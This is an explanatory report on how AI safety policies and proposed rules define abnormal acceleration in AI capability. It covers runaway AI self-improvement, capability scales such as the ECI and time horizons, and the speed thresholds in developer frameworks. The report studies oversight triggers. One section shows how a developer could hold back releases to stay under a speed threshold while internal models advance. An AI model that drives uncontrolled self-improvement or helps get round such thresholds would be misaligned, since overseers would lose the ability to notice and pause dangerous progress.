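# Defining an abnormal jump in AI capability relative to a trend

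## Capability jumps, rates of progress and the scales that measure them

An abnormal jump in AI capability is a gain that is larger, or arrives faster, than an established trend would lead observers to expect. Such jumps matter for policy because AI systems now do part of the work of AI research and development (AI R&D): they write code, run experiments and help analyse the results. If this help became strong enough, each generation of systems could speed up the development of the next, and capability could climb faster than companies or governments can respond. Some safety policies and proposed restrictions therefore try to separate ordinary use of AI in research from runaway self-improvement. One way to draw the line is by the size of the resulting gain. A rule of this kind has to define the usual pace of progress, so that it can permit progress at that pace and trigger a pause, a review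 or some other duty when progress is far faster.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* describes a feedback loop in which AI improves AI software. Each improvement takes more research effort than the last, which slows the loop. Progress is "runaway" in this sense if the software improves faster than the required effort grows, because progress then keeps accelerating even with a fixed stock of computing power. Forethought thinks software probably does improve that fast, though months-long training runs and limited computing power for experiments would slow progress.

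### Bans that name no size of gain

*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan by the nonprofit ControlAI, shows why a numerical threshold is attractive. ControlAI wants governments to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI smarter than humans across a general range of tasks, for at least 20 years. One of the plan's safety conditions is that no AIs improve other AIs. A programmer may still let an assistant correct typos or write a trivial function, but AI may not take a major role in improving AI.

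Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder and director, explained the condition's boundary in a Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. The condition covers only "found systems", ControlAI's term for AI that developers grow through mathematical optimisation, such as large language models, rather than code people write by hand. It would clearly cover GPT-4 helping "considerably" with the development of GPT-5, but not the use of AI to transcribe a meeting or in chip design. Miotti described the cases in between as a spectrum and left the edge cases to courts.

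Critics replied that such a boundary will be either too onerous or too weak. Programmers already let an assistant draft a function and then edit the draft. They could have written it themselves, only more slowly, and the words "major" and "considerably" do not specify how much time saved, or how large a gain in capability, would make the help forbidden. A strict reading would cover everyday work at every AI company, while a loose one would let a company hand most of its research to AI one small function at a time. Limiting the ban to found systems does not solve the problem, because the assistants that programmers use are themselves found systems.

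According to its *The Direct Institutional Plan*, ControlAI has since drafted bills for the UK and the US. Out-Law News reported that the group is working with legislators in other countries on bans on developing superintelligent AI. Such a ban limits how capable AI may become, but not how fast developers may approach that limit. Other proposals rely on human control. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) starts from a red line that international scientists, including Turing Award recipients, suggested in 2024: an AI system should not be able to improve itself or another AI without explicit human approval and participation. According to the paper, the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear.

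*The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)* argues that a prohibition must take effect before the harm, so it has to be tied to measurable precursors. The essay's model is nuclear agreements, which use quantities such as 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. Its examples for AI are particular abilities, such as autonomous replication. A limit on the speed of progress would be a different kind of precursor. The American think tank IFP raised that possibility in August 2026, in response to a letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI development. IFP asked whether pacing should apply to R&D "above a certain speed", and proposed that a government body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, work out thresholds with industry and outside experts.

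Outsiders can check a limit on speed by testing models, which gives it a clear advantage over "major" and "considerably". But it is only a proxy for the feedback loop, and it can fail in both directions. IFP allows that full automation of AI R&D might merely sustain the current trend, in which case AI could take over the research without setting off the rule. People could also set off the rule by speeding up progress without any runaway loop. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) found in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that a forecast made in September 2024 would have slightly underestimated progress over the following year. They think the likely cause was the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

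### A large step and a steeper slope

"Jump" can mean a level jump or a change in the rate of progress. A level jump is the difference in capability score between a new model and whatever it is compared with. The rate of progress is the gain in score per unit of time. The two invented series below are identical through month 12, with a new model every six months, each scoring 5 points higher than the last. After that, one series takes a single large step and then resumes its old slope, while the other changes slope permanently.

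| Month | Old trend | One large step | Steeper slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 6 | 105 | 105 | 105 |
| 12 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 18 | 115 | 125 | 120 |
| 24 | 120 | 130 | 130 |
| 30 | 125 | 135 | 140 |
| 36 | 130 | 140 | 150 |

At month 18, the single-step series has a level jump of 15 points, three times the usual size, compared with 10 points in the steeper series. Its excess progress, the capability gained beyond what the old rate would have produced, then stays at 10 points, a head start of one year. In the steeper series, excess progress is 5 points at month 18, reaches 20 points at month 36 and keeps growing. Both series score 130 at month 24, so a regulator who saw only that score could not tell them apart.

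Measured rates depend heavily on the dates the observer picks. The old trend gains 10 points a year. The stepped series rises at a rate of 30 points a year between months 12 and 18, so its slope ratio (the later rate divided by the earlier one) is 3. The ratio is 1.5 between months 12 and 36, and 1 from month 18 onwards. The steeper series has a ratio of 2 over all three periods.

The size of a level jump also depends on how often models are released. If the developer in the steeper series released a model every three months instead of every six, each level jump would be 5 points, the same size as before, even though progress had doubled in speed. A rule based only on the gap between consecutive models would not detect this change. IFP's most concerning scenarios reflect the same distinction between the size of jumps and the rate of progress. Claude Mythos, a model from the developer Anthropic,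 brought a marked jump in cybersecurity capability, and IFP worries that jumps at least that large could come every week or every day.

Forethought's feedback loop would produce a runaway, unlike either of these series. The slope itself would keep rising, with gains of perhaps 5, 10, 20 and 40 points in successive half-years. The first two or three models in such a series could be mistaken for a step or a lasting change of slope.

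### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Measuring a jump against a trend assumes a scale on which a 5-point difference means the same thing at the bottom as at the top. Plutonium can be measured on such a scale, in kilograms, but AI capability has no natural unit. Miotti complained in the Future of Life Institute interview that the field lacks a science of measuring intelligence.

Researchers usually fall back on benchmarks, fixed sets of test tasks that yield a score between 0% and 100%. A single benchmark serves badly for long trends. Models soon solve nearly all of it, and two models that took different tests have no score in common. Ho and colleagues therefore combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale. The research organisation Epoch AI applies the same approach, with continuously updated data, in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). The core is one equation:

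score(m, b) = σ(α(C − D))

Here m is a model and b is a benchmark. C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how steeply scores rise as capability passes the difficulty. The function σ is an S-shaped curve, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. If α is 1, a model scores 27% when its capability is one unit below the difficulty, 73% when it is one unit above, and 88% when it is two units above. A computer searches for the values of C, D and α that best reproduce the recorded scores.

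Capability and difficulty enter the equation only through their difference, C − D. Adding 10 to every capability and every difficulty leaves all the predicted scores unchanged, so the zero of the scale is arbitrary. The unit is also arbitrary, because multiplying every C and D by 10 and dividing every α by 10 leaves them unchanged too. Ho and colleagues fix both by convention, giving the WinoGrande benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The public ECI uses a rescaled version of the same numbers.

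On the WinoGrande convention, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high setting, 2.65. The percentage difference between them depends on where the scale's zero is placed. It is 66% on these figures, but 9% if 10 is added to both, giving 11.60 and 12.65. The gap of 1.05 stays the same, and researchers can compare other gaps with it. OpenAI's o1-mini, at 2.16, is above GPT-4 by about half that gap. Dividing one gap by another also cancels the unit, so a slope ratio computed on the ECI is the same whichever convention Epoch adopts. The equation also implies that equal gaps in capability multiply a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by the same factor.

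A rule based on the index would share its limits. The index compresses many skills into one number, and Ho and colleagues found that Claude models do better than the equation predicts on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. Choosing different benchmarks would change the scores. Refitting the equation with more data can also change them, so the scores being compared have to come from the same fit.

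### Time horizon and effective compute

Time horizon measures capability in units that are easier to picture. It is the length of task a model completes at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time on tasks that take skilled people two hours. The success rate must be stated because the same model has a shorter horizon at 80%. Time horizons in the best-known series, maintained by the evaluation organisation METR, have grown roughly exponentially, so researchers quote their doubling time.

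Ho and colleagues linked the two scales by comparing their capability scores with METR's horizons for the models that appear in both data sets. The fit gives

time horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

and accounts for about 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon. An extra 0.19 units of capability doubles the horizon, wherever on the scale the model starts. Their estimate of frontier progress, 0.55 units a year, multiplies the horizon by about 7.6 each year. That works out at a doubling time of about four months, the figure in their own footnote, although their main text gives five.

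Effective compute is a measure based on the inputs to AI. It starts with training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, and adjusts for better algorithms, which let a developer reach the same capability with fewer operations. If new algorithms halve the operations needed, a training run of the same size counts double. IFP wants companies to report the drivers of their progress in effective compute, and lists data improvements, distillation (training one model on another's outputs) and scaffolding (the software around a model) among its components.

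Ho and colleagues model a capability index as C = k log F + b, where F is training compute, k sets how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the algorithms. With their average k of 0.168, ten times as much effective compute adds about 0.39 points. This conversion is too uncertain to translate a threshold in effective compute into index points with any confidence. They estimated k from three families of Meta's LLaMA models and got values from 0.12 to 0.20, so the same tenfold increase could add between 0.28 and 0.46 points. Their estimate of algorithmic progress also depends on k, so it is uncertain too. Their central figure is a sixfold annual fall in the compute needed for a given capability, with a range from no fall to fiftyfold.

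### Why "twice as fast" depends on the scale

A ratio of rates survives a new zero or a new unit, but it does not survive a move from a scale that adds to a scale that multiplies. Suppose that capability rises by a steady 0.55 units a year and that the time horizon starts at one hour. The conversion formula then gives these figures:

| Year | Capability gained since the start | Time horizon | Hours gained in the year |
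|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 hour | – |
| 1 | 0.55 | 7.6 hours | 6.6 |
| 2 | 1.10 | 58 hours | 50 |
| 3 | 1.65 | 440 hours | 383 |

Progress in index points is the same each year, so the slope ratio from one year to the next is 1. But the number of hours gained in the second year is 7.6 times the number gained in the first, and it grows by the same factor in the third. A rule that forbade twice the normal rate in hours per year would therefore flag a straight trend in the index as abnormal. Stating the rule as a doubling time removes the discrepancy, since the doubling time is about four months throughout.

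Real accelerations cause the same confusion. If the index slope doubled to 1.10 units a year, the doubling time of the time horizon would halve to about two months, so progress would be twice as fast by either measure. But the time horizon would grow 58-fold a year instead of 7.6-fold, and anyone who compared those multiples would report a more than sevenfold acceleration. Effective compute behaves the same way, so a rule in that unit should count tenfold increases per year, not raw operations. Even then, the scales agree only as far as an empirical fit between capability and time horizon holds. If that relation bends for stronger models, a steady slope on the index will appear as a changing doubling time.

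### The five parts of a definition

A rule might require developers to pause when the industry frontier rises for twelve months at a rate at least twice its average over the previous three years. The frontier is the highest ECI score that any developer's model has reached, and the average is recalculated every January. This rule has only four of the five parts that a definition relative to a trend needs.

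- **Reference point.** The rule compares new models with a trend line through the industry frontier. The alternatives are the frontier score itself and the developer's own previous model.
- **Baseline period.** The previous three years set the normal rate. If they include an unusually slow or fast stretch, the threshold moves with it.
- **Break test.** This is the missing part: a procedure for deciding whether a change in slope or level is larger than noise explains. Without one, a single model with a flattering set of benchmark scores could bring about a pause.
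- **Threshold multiple, with its duration.** The rule sets a multiple of two, sustained for twelve months. Against a normal rate of 10 points a year, the invented series with one large step meets that condition between months 12 and 24, when it gains 20 points. Over 24 months it gains only 15 points a year and escapes.
- **Update rule.** The January recalculation makes this a moving baseline. In the series with the steeper slope, the normal rate would climb to 20 points a year once the slower years had dropped out of the average, and the slope ratio would fall from 2 back to 1. A fixed baseline, estimated once and left alone, would keep it at 2.

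## How developers' safety rules define abnormal acceleration

Three leading AI developers have written rules that take effect when AI progress becomes abnormally fast. The rules appear in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). These are voluntary safety frameworks, in which a company names the capabilities it considers dangerous and the precautions it will take once a model has them. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) tries to turn the three companies' rules into a single numerical rule that every company could accept. The table also includes two earlier versions of Anthropic's rule, because its baseline has changed the most.

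| Rule | Reference point | Baseline period | Multiple | Duration | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.0 | Past AI progress | 2018–2024 | 2 | One year | AI |
| Anthropic, version 3.2 | Progress expected without significant AI contributions | No dates | 2 | One year, as an average | Plausibly the automation of research or engineering |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | As in 3.2, and also the fastest extended progress observed without such contributions | At least three model generations for the observed rate | 2 | One year, as an average | As in 3.2 |
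| OpenAI, version 2 | An equivalent model generation | 2024 | 5 | "Several months" | The model |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | "Historical rates" | No dates | "Substantially" | None | Use of the model in AI development |
| Anterola and colleagues | The developer's own trend | 2018–2024 or 2024 | 5 | At least three months | AI in the wording, absent from the formula |

None of these rules includes a break test, so none of them specifies how to rule out noise.

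The consequences of meeting these definitions also differ. A model that meets OpenAI's definition is "Critical" for self-improvement, and OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind recommends stronger security against theft of the model. Anthropic must submit its risk report to outside reviewers if the public version omits important information. It has also promised to delay development if necessary in some circumstances, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model.

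Each company also has an automation threshold that does not depend on speed. Anthropic's applies if its models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. OpenAI's applies to a "superhuman research-scientist agent". Google DeepMind's applies to a model that could do the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same cost. The safeguards in *Bare Minimum Mitigations* also apply when AI agents significantly automate or accelerate AI development. Automation thresholds cover the case IFP raised, in which AI takes over the research while progress stays on trend.

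Anthropic has since added a restriction that doesn't require measuring the speed of progress or deciding what speed is normal. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, the company will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had recommended 60 to 90 days. The waiting period adds the same number of days to each cycle of the feedback loop, whether progress is fast or slow.

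### How Anthropic's baseline changed

Anthropic introduced a threshold for AI R&D in October 2024. Originally, a model crossed it by fully automating the work of an entry-level remote researcher or by causing "dramatic acceleration in the rate of effective scaling", which means faster growth in effective compute. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defined "dramatic" as two years of average 2018–2024 growth within a single year. Anthropic estimated that average at about 35-fold a year, so two years of growth come to 35 × 35 = 1,225-fold, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000-fold.

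This was a fixed baseline with a stated period, unit and number, so outsiders could work out what the rule required, even if they lacked the data to check whether a company had reached it.

Version 3.0, in February 2026, kept the period but described the threshold as compressing two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. Readers told Anthropic that this description was ambiguous, and version 3.1 replaced it in April. The new text compares progress in "AI aggregate capabilities" with the rate Anthropic would expect without significant AI contributions to AI R&D. Anthropic presented the change mainly as a clarification, although its changelog also mentions "some substantive changes". The change replaced the dates, the unit and the 35-fold estimate with a counterfactual baseline that nobody can observe directly.

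Version 3.2, released later the same month, kept this wording. A footnote explains the doubling with an example. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each grew threefold in a year, effective compute would grow ninefold. Twice that rate would be 81-fold growth in a year, because two years of ninefold growth (9 × 9) would happen in one.

Under the old baseline, 81-fold growth in a year would have fallen well short of the threshold, because on a logarithmic scale it is only 1.24 times as much growth as 35-fold. Anthropic offered the ninefold figure as an illustration, not an estimate, but the comparison shows how much the outcome depends on the baseline number, which no longer appears in the policy.

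The same footnote separates the rate of progress from researchers' productivity. Doubling each researcher's output may not double progress, since a team that writes experiments twice as fast may still have to wait for computers to run them. OpenAI does use productivity for its lower threshold, "High", which corresponds to the gain, relative to 2024, from giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career engineer as an assistant. A company could reach that threshold without any visible change in the slope of its capability scores.

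In July 2026 Anthropic revised the rule again. Version 3.4 also requires progress to be twice as fast as the fastest extended progress the company has observed without significant AI contributions. "Extended" means over at least three model generations, which prevents one unusually large step from setting the baseline. A hypothetical example illustrates the case that prompted the change. Suppose a capability score rose by 10 points a year before AI contributed much to research. With AI it still rises by 10, but without AI it would now rise by only 5, perhaps because improvements have become harder to find. The score is rising at twice the rate it would without AI, which satisfies the speed condition in version 3.2, but version 3.4 requires 20 points a year.

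Anthropic explained that progress at a constant or slowing pace should not count, even if it would be far slower without AI. Other factors might keep offsetting AI's contribution, and the trend would then continue without accelerating. The company wants the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and concedes that it has "proven difficult to operationalize". Version 3.4 also makes the threshold harder to meet by requiring that a continuing trend seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration, whereas version 3.2 required only that it "could".

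### Observed and expected acceleration

Anthropic nevertheless concluded four months later that it had met the threshold. Its rule counts expected acceleration as well as observed acceleration. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes an amended share prospectus of November 10, in which Anthropic based the determination on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models. A day earlier, the company had written in the documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the direction of the research.

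Google DeepMind could not have reached a similar conclusion from a forecast alone, because its threshold applies to a model that "has been used" to accelerate AI development, resulting in faster progress. OpenAI includes both kinds of evidence. Its leading indicator is the research-scientist agent, and it explicitly calls the fivefold acceleration a lagging indicator.

Anterola and colleagues describe a structural reason why acceleration shows up late in measurements. A new model's score reflects research its developer did before the model existed, so it excludes anything the model itself will contribute. Noticing the acceleration takes further time. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports Anthropic's admission, in an earlier version of the prospectus, that it had not always recognised significant acceleration promptly and might fail to do so again.

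A forecast avoids some of this delay but is much harder for outsiders to check. They can recompute a slope from published scores, but to check Anthropic's determination they would need its plans, its unreleased models and its estimate of how fast research would go without AI. Google DeepMind's rule has a similar weakness, because the company reserves the right to use internal information about how far AI has accelerated the company's research.

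All three companies also require AI to be a cause of the acceleration. Anthropic distinguishes automation from "other factors, such as increased headcount, compute, or general productivity", but requires only that a substantial contribution from automation be plausible. This low standard of proof is sensible if the purpose is to act early, since a company that hires people, buys chips and automates its research at the same time will struggle to tell which of them produced a given gain. Google DeepMind expects acceleration to come more from systems of models built into workflows than from any model alone. That would make the acceleration hard to attribute to one model, although Google DeepMind's threshold, like OpenAI's, is a property of a single model.

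### Five times faster for several months

OpenAI's definition requires a model to cause a "generational" improvement, such as the step from o1 to o3, in one fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024. OpenAI's example of four weeks implies that a generation took 20 weeks in 2024. The pace must also hold "sustainably for several months", so one quick release does not qualify. Three months at four weeks per generation would produce about three generations, equivalent to 15 months of progress at the 2024 pace.

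According to *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique of this definition, about three years' worth of progress could accumulate before the rule takes effect. The figure depends on how long "several months" is. At five times the old pace, three years of progress would take a little over seven months. If OpenAI meant three months, 15 months of progress would accumulate, which is still a lot before anyone has to stop.

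The critique also objects that OpenAI has not defined a generational improvement or a way to compare releases. It proposes halting development when METR's 50% time horizon, as measured by an independent body, passes two months. This would replace a limit on speed with a limit on capability. The new limit would need no baseline, but it would stop a developer whether it reached two months slowly or suddenly.

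OpenAI's wording dates from April 2025 and may change. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework after a forthcoming model neared the critical threshold for cyberattacks.

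### Excess progress

Anthropic's multiple of two and OpenAI's multiple of five look far apart, but they apply over different lengths of time. Excess progress gives them a common scale. Let r₀ be the baseline rate in points per year, m the multiple of that rate, and T the time in years for which the faster pace lasts. Progress at the faster pace comes to m × r₀ × T points, while the baseline would have produced r₀ × T. The difference is

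excess progress = (m − 1) × r₀ × T

and dividing by r₀ turns it into years of baseline progress, (m − 1) × T.

Twice the baseline rate for a year adds (2 − 1) × 1 = 1 extra baseline year of progress. Five times the baseline rate for three months adds the same amount, (5 − 1) × 0.25 = 1. Anterola and colleagues derived this equivalence and showed that it also holds for exponential growth. In Anthropic's example of the exponential case, ordinary growth is ninefold a year. A year at double the rate brings 81-fold growth, nine times the usual amount. Three months at five times the rate bring about 15.6-fold growth, which is also nine times the 1.73-fold growth of three ordinary months.

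The equality depends on reading "several months" as three. At five times the baseline rate, each month adds a third of a baseline year of extra progress, so six months would yield two extra years, double Anthropic's amount. The equality also depends on both companies having the same baseline rate. If progress in 2024 was 50% faster than the 2018–2024 average, three months at five times the 2024 pace would yield one extra year of progress at the 2024 pace, or 1.5 extra years at the 2018–2024 average. Treating Anthropic's year as a duration is also an interpretation, because Anthropic mentions a year only to explain what "double the rate" means and has not promised to wait a full year before it decides.

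Even if all these assumptions hold, two rules can correspond to the same amount of excess progress and still give different results for many paths that lead to it. The table assumes that progress runs at the baseline pace before and after the faster stretch.

| Pace | Time at that pace | Excess progress | Twice the baseline over some year? | Five times the baseline over some three months? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
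| 1.5 × baseline | 2 years | 1 baseline year | No | No |
| 2 × baseline | 1 year | 1 baseline year | Yes | No |
| 3 × baseline | 6 months | 1 baseline year | Yes | No |
| 5 × baseline | 3 months | 1 baseline year | Yes | Yes |

Six months at three times the baseline pace produce 1.5 baseline years of progress instead of the usual 0.5. Another six months at the ordinary pace bring the year's total to two baseline years, which meets Anthropic's speed condition. The five-times rule would never apply, because the slope ratio never rises above 3.

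### The harmonized rule

Anterola and colleagues propose a single threshold for the whole industry, which a model meets if it causes progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. To apply it, an auditor would first choose a measure of capability. The paper recommends the ECI because new benchmarks can replace those that models have nearly solved. METR's time horizon already looked close to its ceiling in May 2026. The index only needs to track how fast capability changes, not capture every aspect of it.

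The auditor then fits a line to the scores of one company's models over time, or alternatively to the industry frontier. The slope of this line is r₀. Under the proposal, the baseline period stays fixed so that later acceleration cannot raise the standard auditors use to judge it.

The last step compares the company's newest frontier model with an earlier one. "Frontier" here means that the model scored higher than everything the company had released before. With C for a model's score, t for its release date, n for the newest model and n − k for the model k releases earlier, the rate is

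r = (Cₙ − Cₙ₋ₖ) / (tₙ − tₙ₋ₖ)

The company crosses the threshold if r/r₀ ≥ 5 and the two releases are at least three months apart.

The formula needs k because some companies release models often. An invented developer has a baseline of 12 points a year, and its models score 100 in month 0, 110 in month 2 and 121 in month 4. The score rises 11 points in the last two months, which is 66 points a year, or 5.5 times the baseline. Two months is too short to count, so the auditor goes back one more model and finds a gain of 21 points in four months, or 63 points a year. That is 5.25 times the baseline, so the company has crossed the threshold. If progress is steady or speeding up, the auditor only needs to check the nearest model that is at least three months older, because looking further back cannot raise the rate.

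Testing conditions can also affect the result, because newer models often make better use of long computation and of the software around them. An auditor who tests every model with little computation and basic software may therefore underestimate the newest one, and the measured rate will be a lower bound. By the authors' own figures, Claude Mythos Preview reached a ratio of about 2.7 and did not cross the threshold.

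### Whether the rule is a common minimum

Anterola and colleagues present five times the trend as a floor that the three companies have implicitly accepted. Any of the companies could adopt a stricter rule. The claim is true only if progress faster than five times the trend also crosses each company's own threshold.

Version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the authors quote, passes this test on speed alone. Three months at five times the baseline pace and nine months at the ordinary pace add up to 1.25 + 0.75 = 2 baseline years of progress, twice the normal amount for one year. But version 3.4 took effect on July 8, twelve days before the date on the paper. If Anthropic's fastest extended progress before AI contributed much was 1.5 times its average, the threshold in version 3.4 would require three average years of progress in one year. The same burst would deliver only two, so the floor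 would apply but Anthropic's own rule would not.

OpenAI's threshold passes if "several months" means three months, but fails if it means six. Google DeepMind's also passes, but this is less reassuring because "substantially" has no number attached, so almost any multiple is compatible with it.

The larger gap is that all three companies have accepted special duties when AI drives the acceleration, whereas the formula uses only scores and dates and so cannot identify the cause. A company that brought an enormous data centre into use might exceed the floor without having automated any research. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest checking whether scores on AI research tasks have also accelerated and whether spending on computing power has jumped. They also argue that a rule based on speed would be appropriate even if the cause were uncertain, since faster progress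 increases the risks from cyberattacks and weapons whatever its cause. This is a good argument for adopting the rule, but it does not show that the companies have already agreed to it.

The floor also protects against runaway progress less well than the equivalence suggests. A developer could progress at four times the baseline rate indefinitely. After one year, it would have made three extra baseline years of progress, three times the amount that Anthropic's and OpenAI's thresholds each represent in the derivation, but r/r₀ would still be 4.

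A rule based directly on excess progress would close this gap. It could apply whenever a company gained one extra baseline year of progress within any period of up to twelve months. At twice the baseline rate, it would take effect after a year, at three times after six months, at four times after four months and at five times after three months. Without the twelve-month limit, progress only 10% above the baseline would also trigger the rule after ten years. This rule would be more vulnerable to error, because a single inflated score could look like a year of excess progress overnight. The three-month minimum in the harmonized rule helps to prevent this.

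### How delaying a release lowers the rate

The formula's denominator depends on release dates, which the developer chooses. Suppose the baseline is again 12 points a year and a new model scores 18 points above its predecessor. The developer could release it three months after the predecessor or hold it back.

| Months since the previous model | Rate, points per year | Multiple of baseline | Threshold crossed? |
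|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 72 | 6.0 | Yes |
| 3.5 | 61.7 | 5.1 | Yes |
| 4 | 54 | 4.5 | No |
| 6 | 36 | 3.0 | No |

The multiple falls to exactly five after 3.6 months, so a delay of just over 18 days is enough to avoid triggering the rule. The delay doesn't make the model any less capable, and the company's researchers may already be using it to build the next one.

Delaying one release keeps the company below the threshold only briefly. If it releases the model in month 4 and a successor, another 18 points better, in month 6 as originally planned, the two gains total 36 points in six months, which is again six times the baseline. To stay below the threshold, the company would have to keep delaying releases, and the gap between its released and internal models would grow each time.

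Anterola and colleagues would prefer to use the date on which a model finished training or became available inside the company. Those dates are often secret, so an auditor may have to rely on public release dates. The researchers suggest external audits if companies delay releases to avoid the rule, but delays for other reasons can also distort the measurement. The Straits Times reported in November 2026 that Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models and postponed the full internal deployment of one of them. An auditor using public dates would record slower progress during such a pause, even if the unreleased models were improving faster than before.

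## Comparison with the developer's previous model or the industry's best model

Anterola and colleagues compare each new model with an earlier one from the same company. A rule could instead compare it with the best model from any company, and the two comparisons can give very different results. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scores 7.5 points higher on the ECI than Claude Opus 4.6, which the company released four months earlier. It scores less than one point higher than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro, which held the record at the time.

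### Progress inside one company

Any feedback loop in AI research would begin inside a company, and comparing a developer's new model with its previous one can show its effect there. The developer also keeps much of the same staff, code, data and unpublished methods from one model to the next. New staff and chips could still explain a steep rise, but in a comparison between two companies, any difference between them could explain it too.

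Comparing a new model with the developer's previous one is also convenient for an auditor. A single company can provide both models, so no rival has to cooperate, and the auditor can test them with the same software and the same amount of computation.

Anthropic used this kind of comparison in the 2024 and 2025 versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy to decide when to repeat its full set of dangerous-capability tests. It repeated them if effective compute had grown at least fourfold since the last fully tested model, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, and elicitation means getting better performance from a model through prompts and tools. At the 35-fold annual growth that Anthropic estimated for 2018–2024, effective compute grows fourfold in just under five months, so the two conditions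 would have led to tests at similar intervals.

A false alarm from this trigger would lead only to unnecessary testing. The trigger also caught growth spread over many small releases, because growth was measured from the last model that Anthropic had fully tested, even if the company had released others since. Ten releases that each added 15% to effective compute would together multiply it by about four (1.15¹⁰ ≈ 4.05) and require new tests. The six-month condition covered gains that a measure of effective compute could miss.

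### Which earlier model to use

Without such a running total, a rule based on level jumps can miss frequent small releases. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026 and Claude Opus 4.8 in May. In Epoch AI's scores as of 1 September 2026, Opus 4.7 is 0.95 points above Opus 4.6, and Opus 4.8 is 1.80 points above Opus 4.7. A rule with a three-point threshold would flag neither release.

Dividing each gap by the time between releases solves this problem but amplifies measurement error. The two gaps become 5 and 16 points a year. Epoch's 90% confidence intervals for these models extend about two points in each direction. Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 were released 42 days apart, so an error of one point in the gap between them changes the rate by almost 9 points a year. The difference between 5 and 16 may therefore be entirely due to measurement error.

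Comparing a new model with the developer's previous release causes larger errors when that release was a cheaper product. In March 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Nano, a small model that scores 146.29, ten points below the GPT-5.4 model released 12 days earlier. GPT-5.5 followed in April with a score of 158.67. An auditor who compared GPT-5.5 with Nano would find a gain of 12.4 points in 37 days, or 122 points a year. Compared with GPT-5.4, the gain is 2.2 points in 49 days, or 16 points a year.

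Anterola and colleagues avoid this by counting only models that beat their own company's record. That filter removes Nano, but it can also remove real progress. It excludes OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, from July 2026, because Sol scores 161.06 and GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.71. The Pro version spends more computation on each answer, so the standard GPT-5.5 is the fairer comparison. Sol is 2.4 points above that model after 77 days, a rate of 11 points a year.

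Progress in cheaper models matters for automated research because a company can run many more copies of a cheap model for the same money. An auditor could track each product tier as a separate series. But companies rename and rearrange their tiers, so the auditor would have to decide which models belong in the same series. Comparing a new model with the company's previous best avoids that judgement, so it is the better default, and the cheaper tiers can serve as a check.

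### Models used only inside the company

A developer can use a model for research long before releasing it, or without ever releasing it. In November 2026, the blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, discussed a METR estimate that an internal model was accelerating AI R&D at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and potentially up to 3. Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic had just released, was a variant of a different model, and METR had tested an early version that was stronger at AI R&D than the released one. Anyone who compared only Anthropic's public releases would have missed the internal model and measured a weaker version of Mythos 5.2 than the one METR tested.

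Leaving models out of a comparison can make progress look too sudden as well as too slow. Claude Mythos 5 is a restricted-access version of Fable 5, with the same underlying model but fewer safeguards. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), released with both models, Mythos 5 scored far higher than Opus 4.8 on tests of cyberattack skills such as exploit development. Most of that gain had already appeared two months earlier, in April, when Anthropic offered the only modestly weaker Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners but not to the general public. Comparing Mythos 5 only with Opus 4.8, which was 12 days old, would therefore suggest an extraordinary leap in under two weeks.

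An auditor therefore also needs to see the internal models, because with public data alone, the "previous model" is the last one the company chose to sell.

### Large steps that only catch up

Meta's Llama 4 Maverick scored 133.03 in April 2025, and Meta's next model in Epoch's table, Muse Spark, scored 152.56 a year later. This gain of 19.5 points is the largest in this section, but Muse Spark was still 6.0 points below the industry's best score when it came out. Maverick had been 11.6 points below, and the best score had risen by 13.9 points over the year, from 144.63 to 158.55.

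Any company's gain can be divided in this way:

company's gain = rise in the industry frontier + reduction in the company's distance from it

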